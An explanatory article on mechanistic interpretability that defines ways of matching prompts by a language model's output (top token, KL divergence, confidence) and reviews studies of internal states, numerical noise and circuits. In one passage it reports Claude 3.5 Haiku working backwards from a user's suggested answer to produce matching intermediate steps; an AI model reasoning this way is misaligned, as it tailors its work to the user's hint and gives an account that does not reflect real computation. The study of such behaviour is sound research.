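# Defining output-matched prompt pairs for comparing mechanisms inside language models

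## Why prompts are paired by their output

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Two quite different prompts can lead one model to the same prediction, but the model may not have reached it in the same way both times. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained network carries out, can investigate this with an output-matched pair, which is two different prompts for which one model makes the same prediction under a stated rule. They then look for differences inside the model, hoping to find a difference in mechanism. A mechanism is the computation that leads from prompt to prediction, described so that interventions can test it. The choice of rule matters a lot because "the same prediction" can mean several things.

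### From tokens to a prediction

Most language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer's steps in the form that interpretability researchers mostly use.

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and each token position then has its own running vector. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare these running vectors to a shared memory. Each layer of the network reads from them and adds to them without replacing them.

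A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, or MLP. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of many attention heads. For a given position, each head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of the vectors there, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the vector at the given position. In the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in", a head working at "in" can bring over information from "Lindgren". The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the original vector. The values between the two multiplications are the model's neurons.

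Attention only looks backwards, so the final token is the one position that has access to the whole prompt. Its vector after the last layer is the last-position state, and the model predicts the next token from that vector alone. It multiplies the state by an "unembedding" matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a logit for every token, a raw score that can be any number. A function named softmax then turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

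p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 would become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Together, these probabilities are the next-token distribution.

Each layer only adds to the running vectors, so Ferrando and colleagues can write the logits as a sum of contributions from each attention head, each feed-forward block and the original token vector. Different contributions can therefore add up to the same logit for "Sweden".

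### What researchers compare inside the model

The crudest measurement is activation distance. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, define it as the cosine distance between two internal vectors *a* and *b*, 1 − (a·b)/(|a||b|). It is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. This gives one number per layer but doesn't show what the difference represents.

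A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to represent one property of the input or output. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a second network to express the activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a set of 30 million features. To compare two texts, they divided the number of features active on both by the number active on either. For paragraphs and their translations, the overlap was high in the middle of the network and low near the input and output, where features are specific to one language.

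A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces most of its behaviour on a task. The components might be single attention heads or whole feed-forward blocks. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, test a circuit by replacing the activations of everything outside it with activations from a counterfactual prompt, one that calls for a different answer. They then measure *m*, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the counterfactual answer, and compute the circuit's faithfulness:

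faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and a score of 0 means it does no better than no circuit at all. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, so the model presumably handles the two tasks using different mechanisms.

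Researchers can also count the connections that two circuits share, though a shared component may carry different content in each. A standard test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The *ABBA* and *BABA* templates for such sentences put the names in different orders. According to *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), one attention head plays the same broad role in both templates, but its input signals in the two templates have negative cosine similarity.

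Probes are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but as Sawant and Krejčí point out, this does not explain how the model uses it to produce an output.

Distances, active features and probe readings only describe a model's internal state, so researchers use activation patching when they want to claim that a difference in that state matters for the prediction. They run the model on one prompt, replace an internal activation with the one from another prompt, let the remaining layers run and measure the change in output. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, moving the output of a single feed-forward block from one run to another flips the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

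### Why researchers hold the answer fixed

If one prompt leads to "Sweden" and another to "Japan", the two runs must diverge somewhere before the output, whatever the mechanism. The unembedding matrix is the same for every prompt, so the same final state at the last position cannot produce two different distributions. A researcher who finds that the late layers differ has therefore learned only that the answers differ.

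A case from Lindsey and colleagues shows how misleading this can be. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers traced the features involved and found a chain of two steps: features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to activate a group they labelled "say Austin". With Oakland in place of Dallas, they found the same chain with California in the middle and "say Sacramento" at the end. When they suppressed the Texas features in the first prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". By any ordinary standard this is one mechanism at work on two inputs. A count of shared features would still mark the prompts down as different, partly because of the features that stand for the answer itself. (Lindsey and colleagues picked their examples from the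 successes, and say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.)

Scott and colleagues support the same point with pairs of sentences that they chose because the predictions differ. Each pair uses one ambiguous word, such as "bank", in two senses. They copied the model's internal state at that word from one sentence into its run on the other, then measured how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence the state came from. For words with unrelated meanings, swapping the state in early layers had little effect, with an overlap of 23 to 34 per cent across three models. In late layers, the overlap was 95 to 97 per cent. The late-layer state at that word therefore almost determines the prediction, so comparing late layers largely means comparing answers.

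Different answers do not always produce a large activation distance. In Qwen2.5-32B, the largest of the three models, the median distance for these words rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.42 in the late layers, where the predictions were furthest apart. Late states must differ if the answers do, but cosine distance can understate the difference.

Prompts that ask for the same thing also show signs of the problem. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, gave two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, many rewordings of the same factual queries, such as "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]". For each pair of rewordings, they measured how often the two led to the same prediction and how far the neurons they activated overlapped. Among human-written prompts, pairs that agreed more often in their predictions tended to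 have more overlap, with a correlation of 0.66 in the smaller model and 0.60 in the larger. Some of this probably comes from wording, since pairs with more similar wording also tended to score higher on both measures. Still, if a researcher compares prompts without regard to their output, the results will reflect this link as well as any other effects.

### One answer, two routes

Pairing prompts by their output is useful because a model can reach the same answer in different ways. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may be recalling a fact about the Swedish children's author that it stored during training. Or it may have learned that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to be born in Sweden, in which case it would give the same answer for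 many people it has no information about. Accuracy cannot distinguish the two because the answer is correct either way, but Saynova and colleagues find that they leave different traces inside the model.

A researcher can pair the Lindgren prompt with the same prompt about an invented person who has a Swedish-sounding name. The model cannot have memorised a fact about someone who does not exist, so if it again predicts "Sweden", the prediction likely comes from the name. Because the two answers match, a remaining difference inside the model might be the difference between recalling and guessing. It might also come from something less relevant, such as one name having more tokens than the other.

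In a second example, from arithmetic, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the square root of 0.64. Their tracing indicated that the model actually computed it, using the square root of 64. In another problem, the model had to compute the cosine of 23423, which it cannot do directly, and then multiply by 5. The user had suggested that the final answer was 4, so the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 for the cosine. Both routes lead to the digit 8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the result of the second problem changed too, but the model still got the square root right.

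A model can also use more than one route on a single prompt. In the Dallas example, the two-step chain ran alongside a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. So in practice a model may partly "recall" and partly "guess", with both adding to the logit of "Sweden" in one run.

Kervadec and colleagues looked more systematically for different pathways to similar outputs. They compared human-written prompts with prompts that an algorithm had found by trial and error. Some of the algorithm's prompts were gibberish, like "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]", and others were strings of vectors that correspond to no tokens. On a scale from 0 to 100, the neurons that two prompts activated overlapped by 33 to 66 when the prompts were of the same kind, but by only 13 to 26 when they were of different kinds. The correlation between activation overlap and output agreement also nearly disappeared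 across kinds. Between human prompts and gibberish, it was 0.01 in the smaller model and 0.13 in the larger. They conclude that the models process the two kinds along different pathways even when the output is similar.

### Three meanings of "the same prediction"

In OPT-350m, however, the human-written prompts gave the right answer 29.5 per cent of the time and the vector prompts 54.9 per cent. The average entropy of the next-token distribution, which is higher when the probability is spread more widely, was 5.0 for the human-written prompts and 2.1 for the vector prompts. Even where two prompts agreed on the top answer, one may have given it far more probability than the other, which could explain some of the difference in neurons. Whether such a pair counts as matched depends on the matching rule, for which there are three main candidates.

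Two prompts have a top-token match if they have the same most likely next token. They have a distribution match if the KL divergence between their next-token distributions is below a chosen tolerance. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the two sets of probabilities, weighted by the first set. Two prompts have a confidence match if their distributions are equally concentrated, as measured by the top token's probability, its margin over the second most likely token, or the entropy.

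Whether a matching rule is suitable depends on the question the comparison has to answer. Someone who asks why a model ranks "Sweden" first can tolerate differences further down the list, but those differences would spoil a study of how the model weighs "Norway" against "Denmark". *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), similarly observes that in patching, the choice of counterfactual prompt largely defines the task, as does the choice of metric. If the counterfactual to the sentence about Mary and John replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

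The toy example below shows where the rules give different results. Real vocabularies are large (the OPT models have 50,265 tokens), so the table uses only three tokens. P1 to P6 are six prompts to one model, and all the probabilities are made up.

| Prompt | Sweden | Norway | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| P2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| P3 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| P4 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
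| P5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| P6 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

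## Matching on the most likely next token

In the table of made-up prompts, P1 to P4 have "Sweden" as their most likely next token, and P5 and P6 have "Norway". A top-token match uses only this information. Two prompts x and x′ match if

argmax_i p(i | x) = argmax_i p(i | x′)

where argmax picks out the token *i* with the highest probability. Softmax keeps the tokens in the order of their logits, so a researcher can compare the highest logits directly and skip the probabilities.

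The rule is popular partly because it needs only one run per prompt and no choice of tolerance. It also lets researchers sort a large collection of prompts into groups without comparing every pair, since two prompts that both match a third must match each other. Rules with a tolerance lack this property because small differences can add up. The result is easy to read and shows what a user would see under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most likely token.

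A drawback of this rule is that it constrains little besides which token is most likely. P1 and P3 match, although P1 gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.70 and P3 gives it only 0.40. P4 and P5 don't match, although none of their probabilities differ by more than 0.01. P5 matches P6, although P5 gives "Norway" a probability of 0.41 and P6 gives it 0.70. With a vocabulary as large as that of the OPT models, a token could in principle be the most likely with a probability of about 0.00002.

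The rule leaves the last-position state similarly free. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, write the condition for predicting token *y* as

(w_y − w_j) · u ≥ b_j − b_y for every other token j

Here *u* is the state, *w_j* is the unembedding column for token *j*, and *b_j* is a constant that some models add to that token's logit. Each inequality cuts off part of the space of possible states, and any state in the remaining region gives the same top token. If the constants are zero, doubling *u* doubles every logit and keeps their order. The logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example become 4, 2 and 0, and the top token's probability rises from 0.67 to 0.87.

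### Near ties

P4's logits for "Sweden" and "Norway" differ by ln(0.41/0.40), or about 0.025. Rounding can erase a gap this small. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software picks that order according to how many prompts it is processing together. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits alone and in a batch, which can change the top token if two logits are close.

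Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. They estimate that switching format changes a logit by about 0.026, which is as large as P4's gap, so the difference between P4 and P5 could come from running the same prompt in both formats. When they gave 100 maths problems to TinyLlama-1.1B in both formats, the generated answers diverged for 59. Where they diverged, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases BF16 gave an exact tie. In a comparison group of answers that stayed the same, the median gap was 5.9.

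A single next token is less likely to diverge than these answers, which have many tokens and so many chances to differ. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) changed only the batch size for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The first generated token changed for 2.1 per cent of inputs in BF16, 0.4 per cent in FP16, and none of the 5,610 inputs per model in the 32-bit format FP32. The internal states at the end of the prompt also changed. In BF16, the median shift was 0.5 to 1.3 per cent of the state's length, depending on the model, so a difference of that size between two matched prompts is not evidence that the model processes them differently.

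Running the model in FP32 removes most of this noise. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also recommends this, after finding that the top two tokens are often almost tied in reasoning models. A researcher can also discard prompts whose top two logits are very close, though that adds a condition on confidence. Neither remedy makes P4 and P5 match, because they would fail the rule even in exact arithmetic.

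### When the next token is not the answer

Other problems arise because researchers usually care about answers, and an answer is not always one token.

Many vocabularies contain a word both with and without a leading space. A prompt that ends in "Answer:" tends to lead to " D", and the same prompt with a space after the colon leads to "D". These are different tokens, so the rule rejects the pair. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that the choice of token also shifts accuracy on multiple-choice questions by up to 11 per cent and changes which model ranks first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct leads when the space is a separate token, and Qwen 2.5 72B leads when the space and the letter form one token.

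Ending every prompt in the same way is probably safer than stripping the spaces and counting both tokens as "D". Even if the tokens are counted as the same, the two last-position states would still have to produce different top tokens, so the late layers would differ for the reason that matching was supposed to remove.

Answers of several tokens cause the opposite error. "The largest city in the United States is" and "The capital of India is" may both have "New" as their top token. They would then match even though the model is about to write "New York" and "New Delhi". *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), which examines how expressions of uncertainty in a prompt affect the answer, avoids this by dropping questions whose answers are longer than one word or outside the vocabulary. The paper points out that the remaining answers are more common ones, which models are more likely to have learned.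 In a comparison of recall with guessing, the filter might therefore remove many of the guesses.

Synonyms split the probability of one answer between several tokens. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which compete for probability even where they mean the same thing. In the made-up numbers below, the two words have a total probability of 0.55 after each prompt, but the top token is "phone" for Q1 and "computer" for Q2.

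| Prompt | computer | PC | phone | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Q2 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that synonyms can't change which listed answer is most likely if the total probability outside the list of allowed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two answers on it. If the list is "computer" and "phone", Q2 meets this condition, with 0.13 outside the list and a gap of 0.17, but Q1 doesn't, with 0.35 outside and a gap of 0.05.

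Filler words can also produce false matches. If a model is about to answer one question with "the Netherlands" and another with "the Philippines", both prompts have "the" as their top token. Models trained to follow instructions often begin with a phrase such as "I believe the answer is", and *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first token heavily misrepresents what such models go on to write. Even when the first token is a valid option label, it can mislead. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) notes that an opening "A" may only be an article, as in "A better choice would be C".

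One remedy is prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer so that the next token has to be the answer. Another is to take the argmax over a fixed list of options, but this changes the rule, because the most likely option on the list may have a tiny probability and may not be the model's top token.

### Machine-made prompts with similar output

Kervadec and colleagues came close to a top-token match in 2023, when they compared neurons across human-written and machine-made prompts. They took the model's prediction from its whole vocabulary. But they measured agreement and neuron overlap for each pair of prompt templates, pooling all the subjects that could fill the template's [X] slot. They counted a neuron as active if its value was above zero for more than 20 per cent of those subjects.

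The overlap therefore includes cases where the two templates gave different answers. In OPT-350m, the gibberish prompts were right 43.4 per cent of the time, about 14 points more than the human-written ones, so the two kinds must have disagreed in at least roughly 14 per cent of cases. So the weak correlation across kinds of prompt does not show that prompts with the same answer use different neurons.

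Kervadec and colleagues measured confidence but did not match prompts on it. In OPT-350m, the gibberish prompts had an average entropy of 4.3, much closer than the vector prompts to the human-written prompts' average. The gibberish prompts still had low neuron overlap with the human-written ones, so a difference in confidence probably does not fully explain this.

Unusual wording might explain more. A simple classifier could use the neurons of any single layer to distinguish any two kinds of prompt, even on types of fact absent from its training data and with about 99.5 per cent of its weights at zero. Some of the neurons typical of gibberish prompts responded to programming terms such as "iterator" and "json". A few neurons like these would let a classifier succeed even if the model retrieved the fact in the same way for both prompts. To settle this, a study would have to compare neurons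 only on cases where the top token and its probability both match, and control for the wording.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, matched individual pairs, and they did so on 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters plus a small model that they trained on children's stories. They started with a natural prompt such as "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website." They sampled continuations from the model, then used a search algorithm to find another string that made those continuations likely. For this prompt, the algorithm found a string that begins "onas books auored A gateway URL". The score for a pair is an estimate of the KL divergence over whole continuations:

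d(p* ‖ p) = (1/n) Σ_i [log P(d_i | p*) − log P(d_i | p)]

where *p** is the natural prompt, *p* is the optimized one and *d_1* to *d_n* are the sampled continuations. They kept pairs with a score of 10 or less, which left between 532 and 1,156 of the 1,200 prompts for each open model.

Since the score covers whole continuations, it can distinguish "New York" from "New Delhi" where the top token can't. But it doesn't guarantee that the top tokens match, and 10 is a generous limit. With natural logarithms, it allows the sampled continuations to be about 22,000 times less likely, by geometric mean, after the optimized prompt than after the original. The difference may be spread over many tokens or be mostly in the first one. Melamed and colleagues also did not match confidence at the next token, so some pairs may differ in both their top token and the model's confidence in it.

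Probes on the final token's activations could distinguish optimized prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, even when they used only a few dimensions. The same kind of probe was near chance at distinguishing natural prompts from each other or from randomly generated ones. The result for random prompts suggests that the probes did more than detect strange text. Still, the optimized prompts contained unusually rare tokens, and some ended in odd punctuation, which a probe on the final token could easily detect.

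Melamed and colleagues then tested whether the optimized prompts relied more heavily on the dimensions that distinguished them. They set these dimensions to zero and measured the overlap in the ten most likely next tokens. They had expected this to affect optimized prompts more, but in most layers it affected both kinds about equally. So a probe can separate two prompts with similar output using a difference that matters no more to one prediction than to the other. This makes claims about mechanisms based on probes alone look weak, including the classifier result from 2023.

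They also converted each layer's vector at the final token into a next-token distribution. In the instruction-tuned models, the paired prompts' distributions started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. The convergence is expected, because they had selected the pairs for similar output. The middle layers are the more promising place to look for a difference in mechanism.

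### Answers that stay the same while states shift

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They kept the question fixed and altered the image, for example by shifting it a few pixels, rotating it by 30 degrees or writing "Answer is B" on it, always using the letter of an option the model had not chosen. They tested eight models from the Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma-3 families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took the option with the highest log-likelihood as the model's answer, so they matched outputs over the listed options, not the whole vocabulary.

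The table gives their results for three models on SEEDBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. The first figure in each cell is the share of altered images that changed the answer. The second is the average internal drift, measured as cosine distance and given here as a percentage of the average distance between unrelated images.

| Alteration | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
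|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift | 6.2 / 4.1 | 9.7 / 10.5 | 14.5 / 10.5 |
| Rotation | 12.2 / 8.8 | 17.3 / 19.7 | 25.9 / 18.2 |
| Written answer | 19.2 / 77.7 | 20.3 / 18.3 | 31.6 / 21.0 |

Wani and colleagues emphasise the 77.7 per cent figure because it means text on an image can move the smallest Qwen model's state almost as far as a different image would. The Gemma models changed their answers at least as often, but their states moved much less, so the size of this effect seems to depend on the model.

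The drift in the table is also averaged over the words of a freely phrased answer, so a change of phrasing adds to it. The state at the last token before the answer gives a cleaner measurement. In Qwen3-VL-2B, with the options listed in the prompt, the cosine distance at that token was 0.082 for written answers and 0.005 for small shifts. Written text still moves the state more than small shifts do, but the state stays fairly close to where it was.

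It is less clear how much of the drift occurs when the answer stays the same. Wani and colleagues do not report restricting the drift averages to images whose answer did not change, and almost one in five written answers changed the Qwen model's choice. They define a margin, the log-probability of the chosen option minus that of its strongest rival, and warn that it can shrink while the answer stays the same, but they do not match on it or on the full distribution. Their states come from the final layer, which feeds directly into the logits, so a loss of confidence would also appear as drift. The model could therefore have reached its answer in a new way, or in the old way with a smaller margin.

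Shi and colleagues asked whether the state behind a text model's correct answer stays stable when the question changes form. They collected 2,592 facts and 1,819 maths problems and wrote 76,766 queries about them, varying the wording, format, context and language. They tested 16 models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Gemma-3 and Llama families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

For each item, they recorded the state at the final prompt token and averaged it over queries of the same kind. They then removed any shift that was common to all items, such as the general effect of asking in another language. This took away 93 to 96 per cent of the squared drift. They divided the remaining distance from the original question's state by the typical distance between two different items of the same type. If *D* is the result, the item's stability is

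LSS = 1 / (1 + D)

A score of 0.5 means rephrasing the question moves the state as far as switching to a different fact of the same type. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.407 on facts, including those it got wrong, so on average rephrasing moved its state farther than switching facts did.

Stability was associated with reliability. Among items that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly in their original form, those with high stability had an accuracy of 83.8 per cent on kinds of query left out of the stability score, compared with 66.3 per cent for those with low stability. Patching gave causal evidence too. Shi and colleagues replaced the final-token state of a reworded query with the one from the original question, which restored the right answer in 87 per cent of cases in the last quarter of layers. A state from a different item of the same type restored it in only 7 per cent. The gap was smaller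 in earlier layers, with rates of 38 and 36 per cent just before the middle of the network and 64 and 34 per cent in the third quarter.

Shi and colleagues matched outputs on correctness. Two other language models judged the factual answers, so "Dutch" and "The language is Dutch" would both count as right. This avoids false mismatches from synonyms and filler, but the measured state determines the first token, so it must differ when two correct answers start with different words. For facts, the instruction to give the shortest correct answer limits this problem. For maths, the models wrote out their working first, so the measured state may come hundreds of tokens before the answer.

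They also did not match confidence or the full distribution. A correct answer with a probability of 0.4 counts the same as one with 0.9, although rewording will presumably change the first more easily, whatever the mechanism. In one check, they predicted which answers would fail using features of the output alone, then added the stability scores. Adding LSS raised the result for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.7150 to 0.7169, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding a second score, for how well the distances between items keep their order, raised it to 0.7333. The output therefore probably already contained much of the internal measure's information about reliability, in details that can differ between prompts matched only on the answer.

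## Matching on the whole next-token distribution

A distribution match compares the probabilities of all the tokens, not just which one comes first, and researchers usually measure it with the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler. If *P* and *Q* are the next-token distributions after two prompts, then

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_i P(i) ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

The ratio compares the probability of token *i* after the first prompt with its probability after the second. Its logarithm is positive if the token is more likely after the first prompt, negative if it is less likely, and zero if it is equally likely. Each log ratio is weighted by P(i), so the sum is the average log ratio over the tokens the model would produce after the first prompt. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The sum is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

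In the table of made-up prompts, "Sweden" has a probability of 0.70 for both P1 and P2, so it contributes nothing to the KL divergence. "Norway" contributes 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.139, and "Denmark" contributes 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.20), or −0.069. The total is about 0.069 nats. P1 and P2 have the same top token and the same confidence, so of the three rules, only a distribution match can separate them.

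KL divergence depends on the order of the prompts. KL(P1 ‖ P3) is 0.188, but KL(P3 ‖ P1) is 0.201. The gap grows when a token is almost impossible after one prompt but not the other. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1 after prompt A and one in a million after prompt B, and one other token has the remaining probability in each case. KL(A ‖ B) is then 1.06, but KL(B ‖ A) is only 0.11, because the average over B's distribution gives the first token almost no weight.

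If B gave the token a probability of exactly zero, KL(A ‖ B) would be infinite. Softmax never produces a zero in exact arithmetic, but rounding can. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 38 per cent of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's probabilities became zero in FP16. One of PyTorch's KL functions returned infinity at almost every position when used to compare the model with slightly compressed copies of itself.

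### Symmetric and bounded alternatives

A matching rule shouldn't depend on which prompt comes first. One solution is to require a small KL in both directions. Another is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

*M* gives every token at least half the probability it has in *P* or *Q*, so no ratio can exceed 2. The result therefore lies between 0 and ln 2 (about 0.693) with natural logarithms, or between 0 and 1 with base-2 logarithms. Papers use both bases, so two published figures may differ by a factor of 1.44 only because of the choice of base.

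Total variation is simpler still:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_i |P(i) − Q(i)|

The total variation distance between *P* and *Q* is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of tokens, such as all country names. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, use it to bound how well any yes/no test on the next few tokens could tell two sources of text apart. If the total variation is 0.05, no such test could answer "yes" more than 5 percentage points more often for one source than for the other.

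Pinsker's inequality connects this to KL:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P ‖ Q) / 2 )

Researchers can use Pinsker's inequality to turn a KL tolerance into a limit on probabilities. An event's probability can differ between the two distributions by at most the square root of half the KL divergence. The square root makes small tolerances less strict than they look. A tolerance of 0.001 nats allows a difference of up to 0.022, a tolerance of 0.01 allows 0.071, and a tolerance of 0.1 allows 0.224. At 2 nats or more, the limit is at least 1, so it doesn't constrain the probabilities. Melamed and colleagues used a cutoff of 10 for whole continuations, which is far above that level.

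Here are the measures for five pairs from the made-up table, with KL taken from the first prompt to the second.

| Pair | Same top token | KL | JSD | TV | Pinsker's limit on TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P2 | yes | 0.069 | 0.017 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| P1, P3 | yes | 0.188 | 0.048 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| P5, P6 | yes | 0.180 | 0.043 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| P4, P5 | no | 0.00025 | 0.00006 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| P1, P6 | no | 0.626 | 0.147 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

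### Where KL and the top token disagree

P4 and P5 have by far the smallest KL in the table but different top tokens. P1 and P3 agree on "Sweden" but have a KL more than 700 times as large. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six prompts, seven pass the top-token rule and four pass a KL rule with a tolerance of 0.1, but only P1 with P2 and P3 with P4 pass both.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B whether the subject of a short biography was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gender of the words in the text. Changing a biography to female lowered the model's log-odds for "professor" by about half a unit on average, but the answer rarely changed. The swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a simple rewording did. A top-token match would therefore have accepted nearly all of these pairs, although the model was responding to gender.

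A strict enough KL tolerance does guarantee the same top token. If the total variation is *t*, the leading token can lose at most *t* and its rival can gain at most *t*, so the order is safe if the gap between them is more than 2*t*. With Pinsker's inequality, this becomes

p(first) − p(second) > √(2 × tolerance)

For P1, with a gap of 0.50, any tolerance below 0.125 is enough. For P4, with a gap of 0.01, the tolerance would have to be below 0.00005.

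A study of why a model gives a particular answer should therefore require both rules, unless the gaps are wide enough for the KL rule alone to ensure the same top token. In a study of how a model divides its probability between several words, P4 and P5 are an excellent match, and requiring the same top token would needlessly exclude them.

### Setting a tolerance

A KL value is small only in comparison with others. A researcher can find a sensible range by measuring the KL for pairs whose relation is already known, starting with a prompt paired with itself.

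If the tolerance were smaller than the numerical noise between runs, some prompts would fail to match themselves. Yang, Tang and colleagues ran the same model on the same text once token by token, reusing stored results for the earlier tokens, and once in a single pass. The KL between the two runs was about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ in FP32, 0.000018 in FP16 and 0.0011 in BF16. The KL between P4 and P5 is 0.00025, which is smaller than the BF16 difference between those two runs.

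Other measurements in BF16 suggest noise of a similar size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a KL of around 0.001, with occasional spikes, between the software that generated a model's answers and the software that trained it. The KL stayed at exactly zero when the company made the two give bit-for-bit identical results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also found that the top token's probability typically varied by a few thousandths across batch sizes. Single prompts can vary more than these averages, so a high percentile of the repeated runs is a safer lower bound than the mean.

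The KL calculation can add its own error, because a small KL is the remainder after larger positive and negative terms cancel, and rounding errors in those terms can be larger than the remainder. In the comparison of the two ways of running the model, Yang, Tang and colleagues found that PyTorch's usual function was off by more than 600 per cent in FP32 and FP16, and gave negative values. The standard advice is to set negative values to zero, but a matching rule would then treat those pairs as perfect matches. They recommend calculating KL from the logits instead of from rounded probabilities, with a formula that adds only non-negative terms. This reduced the error to less than 0.05 per cent.

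The same problem affects some comparisons of circuits, since one way to find a circuit is to remove each connection in turn and measure the resulting KL. In three tests on GPT-2 models in FP32, standard software gave 19 to 59 per cent of connections a score that was negative or more than 10 per cent off. Most of the wrong scores were tiny, so the strongest connections kept their ranking. Rounding alone might still cause connections near the cutoff to appear in one circuit and not in another.

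Rewordings of a prompt provide a second reference, because they show how much the output changes when the meaning stays the same. Yang, Levy and colleagues developed this comparison to test claims of bias. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 per cent of its answers to medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1 per cent when they paraphrased a single sentence, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of bias.

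When paraphrases changed 5 per cent of the tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reversed 6 per cent of its answers on whether a patient could manage at home, and when they changed 60 per cent, it reversed 14 per cent. Yang, Levy and colleagues therefore instruct the paraphrasing model to change about the same share of tokens as the edit under study. They also show that comparing an edit with random variation alone is not enough. In 14 of 24 comparisons, an edit to the prompt had more effect than the randomness of sampled answers, but in 12 of those 14 it did not have significantly more effect than a paraphrase.

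Paraphrases written by a language model may alter the meaning slightly, which inflates the reference. This makes a test for bias more conservative, because the effect has to be larger to count, but it makes a matching rule more lenient, because the higher tolerance lets in worse matches.

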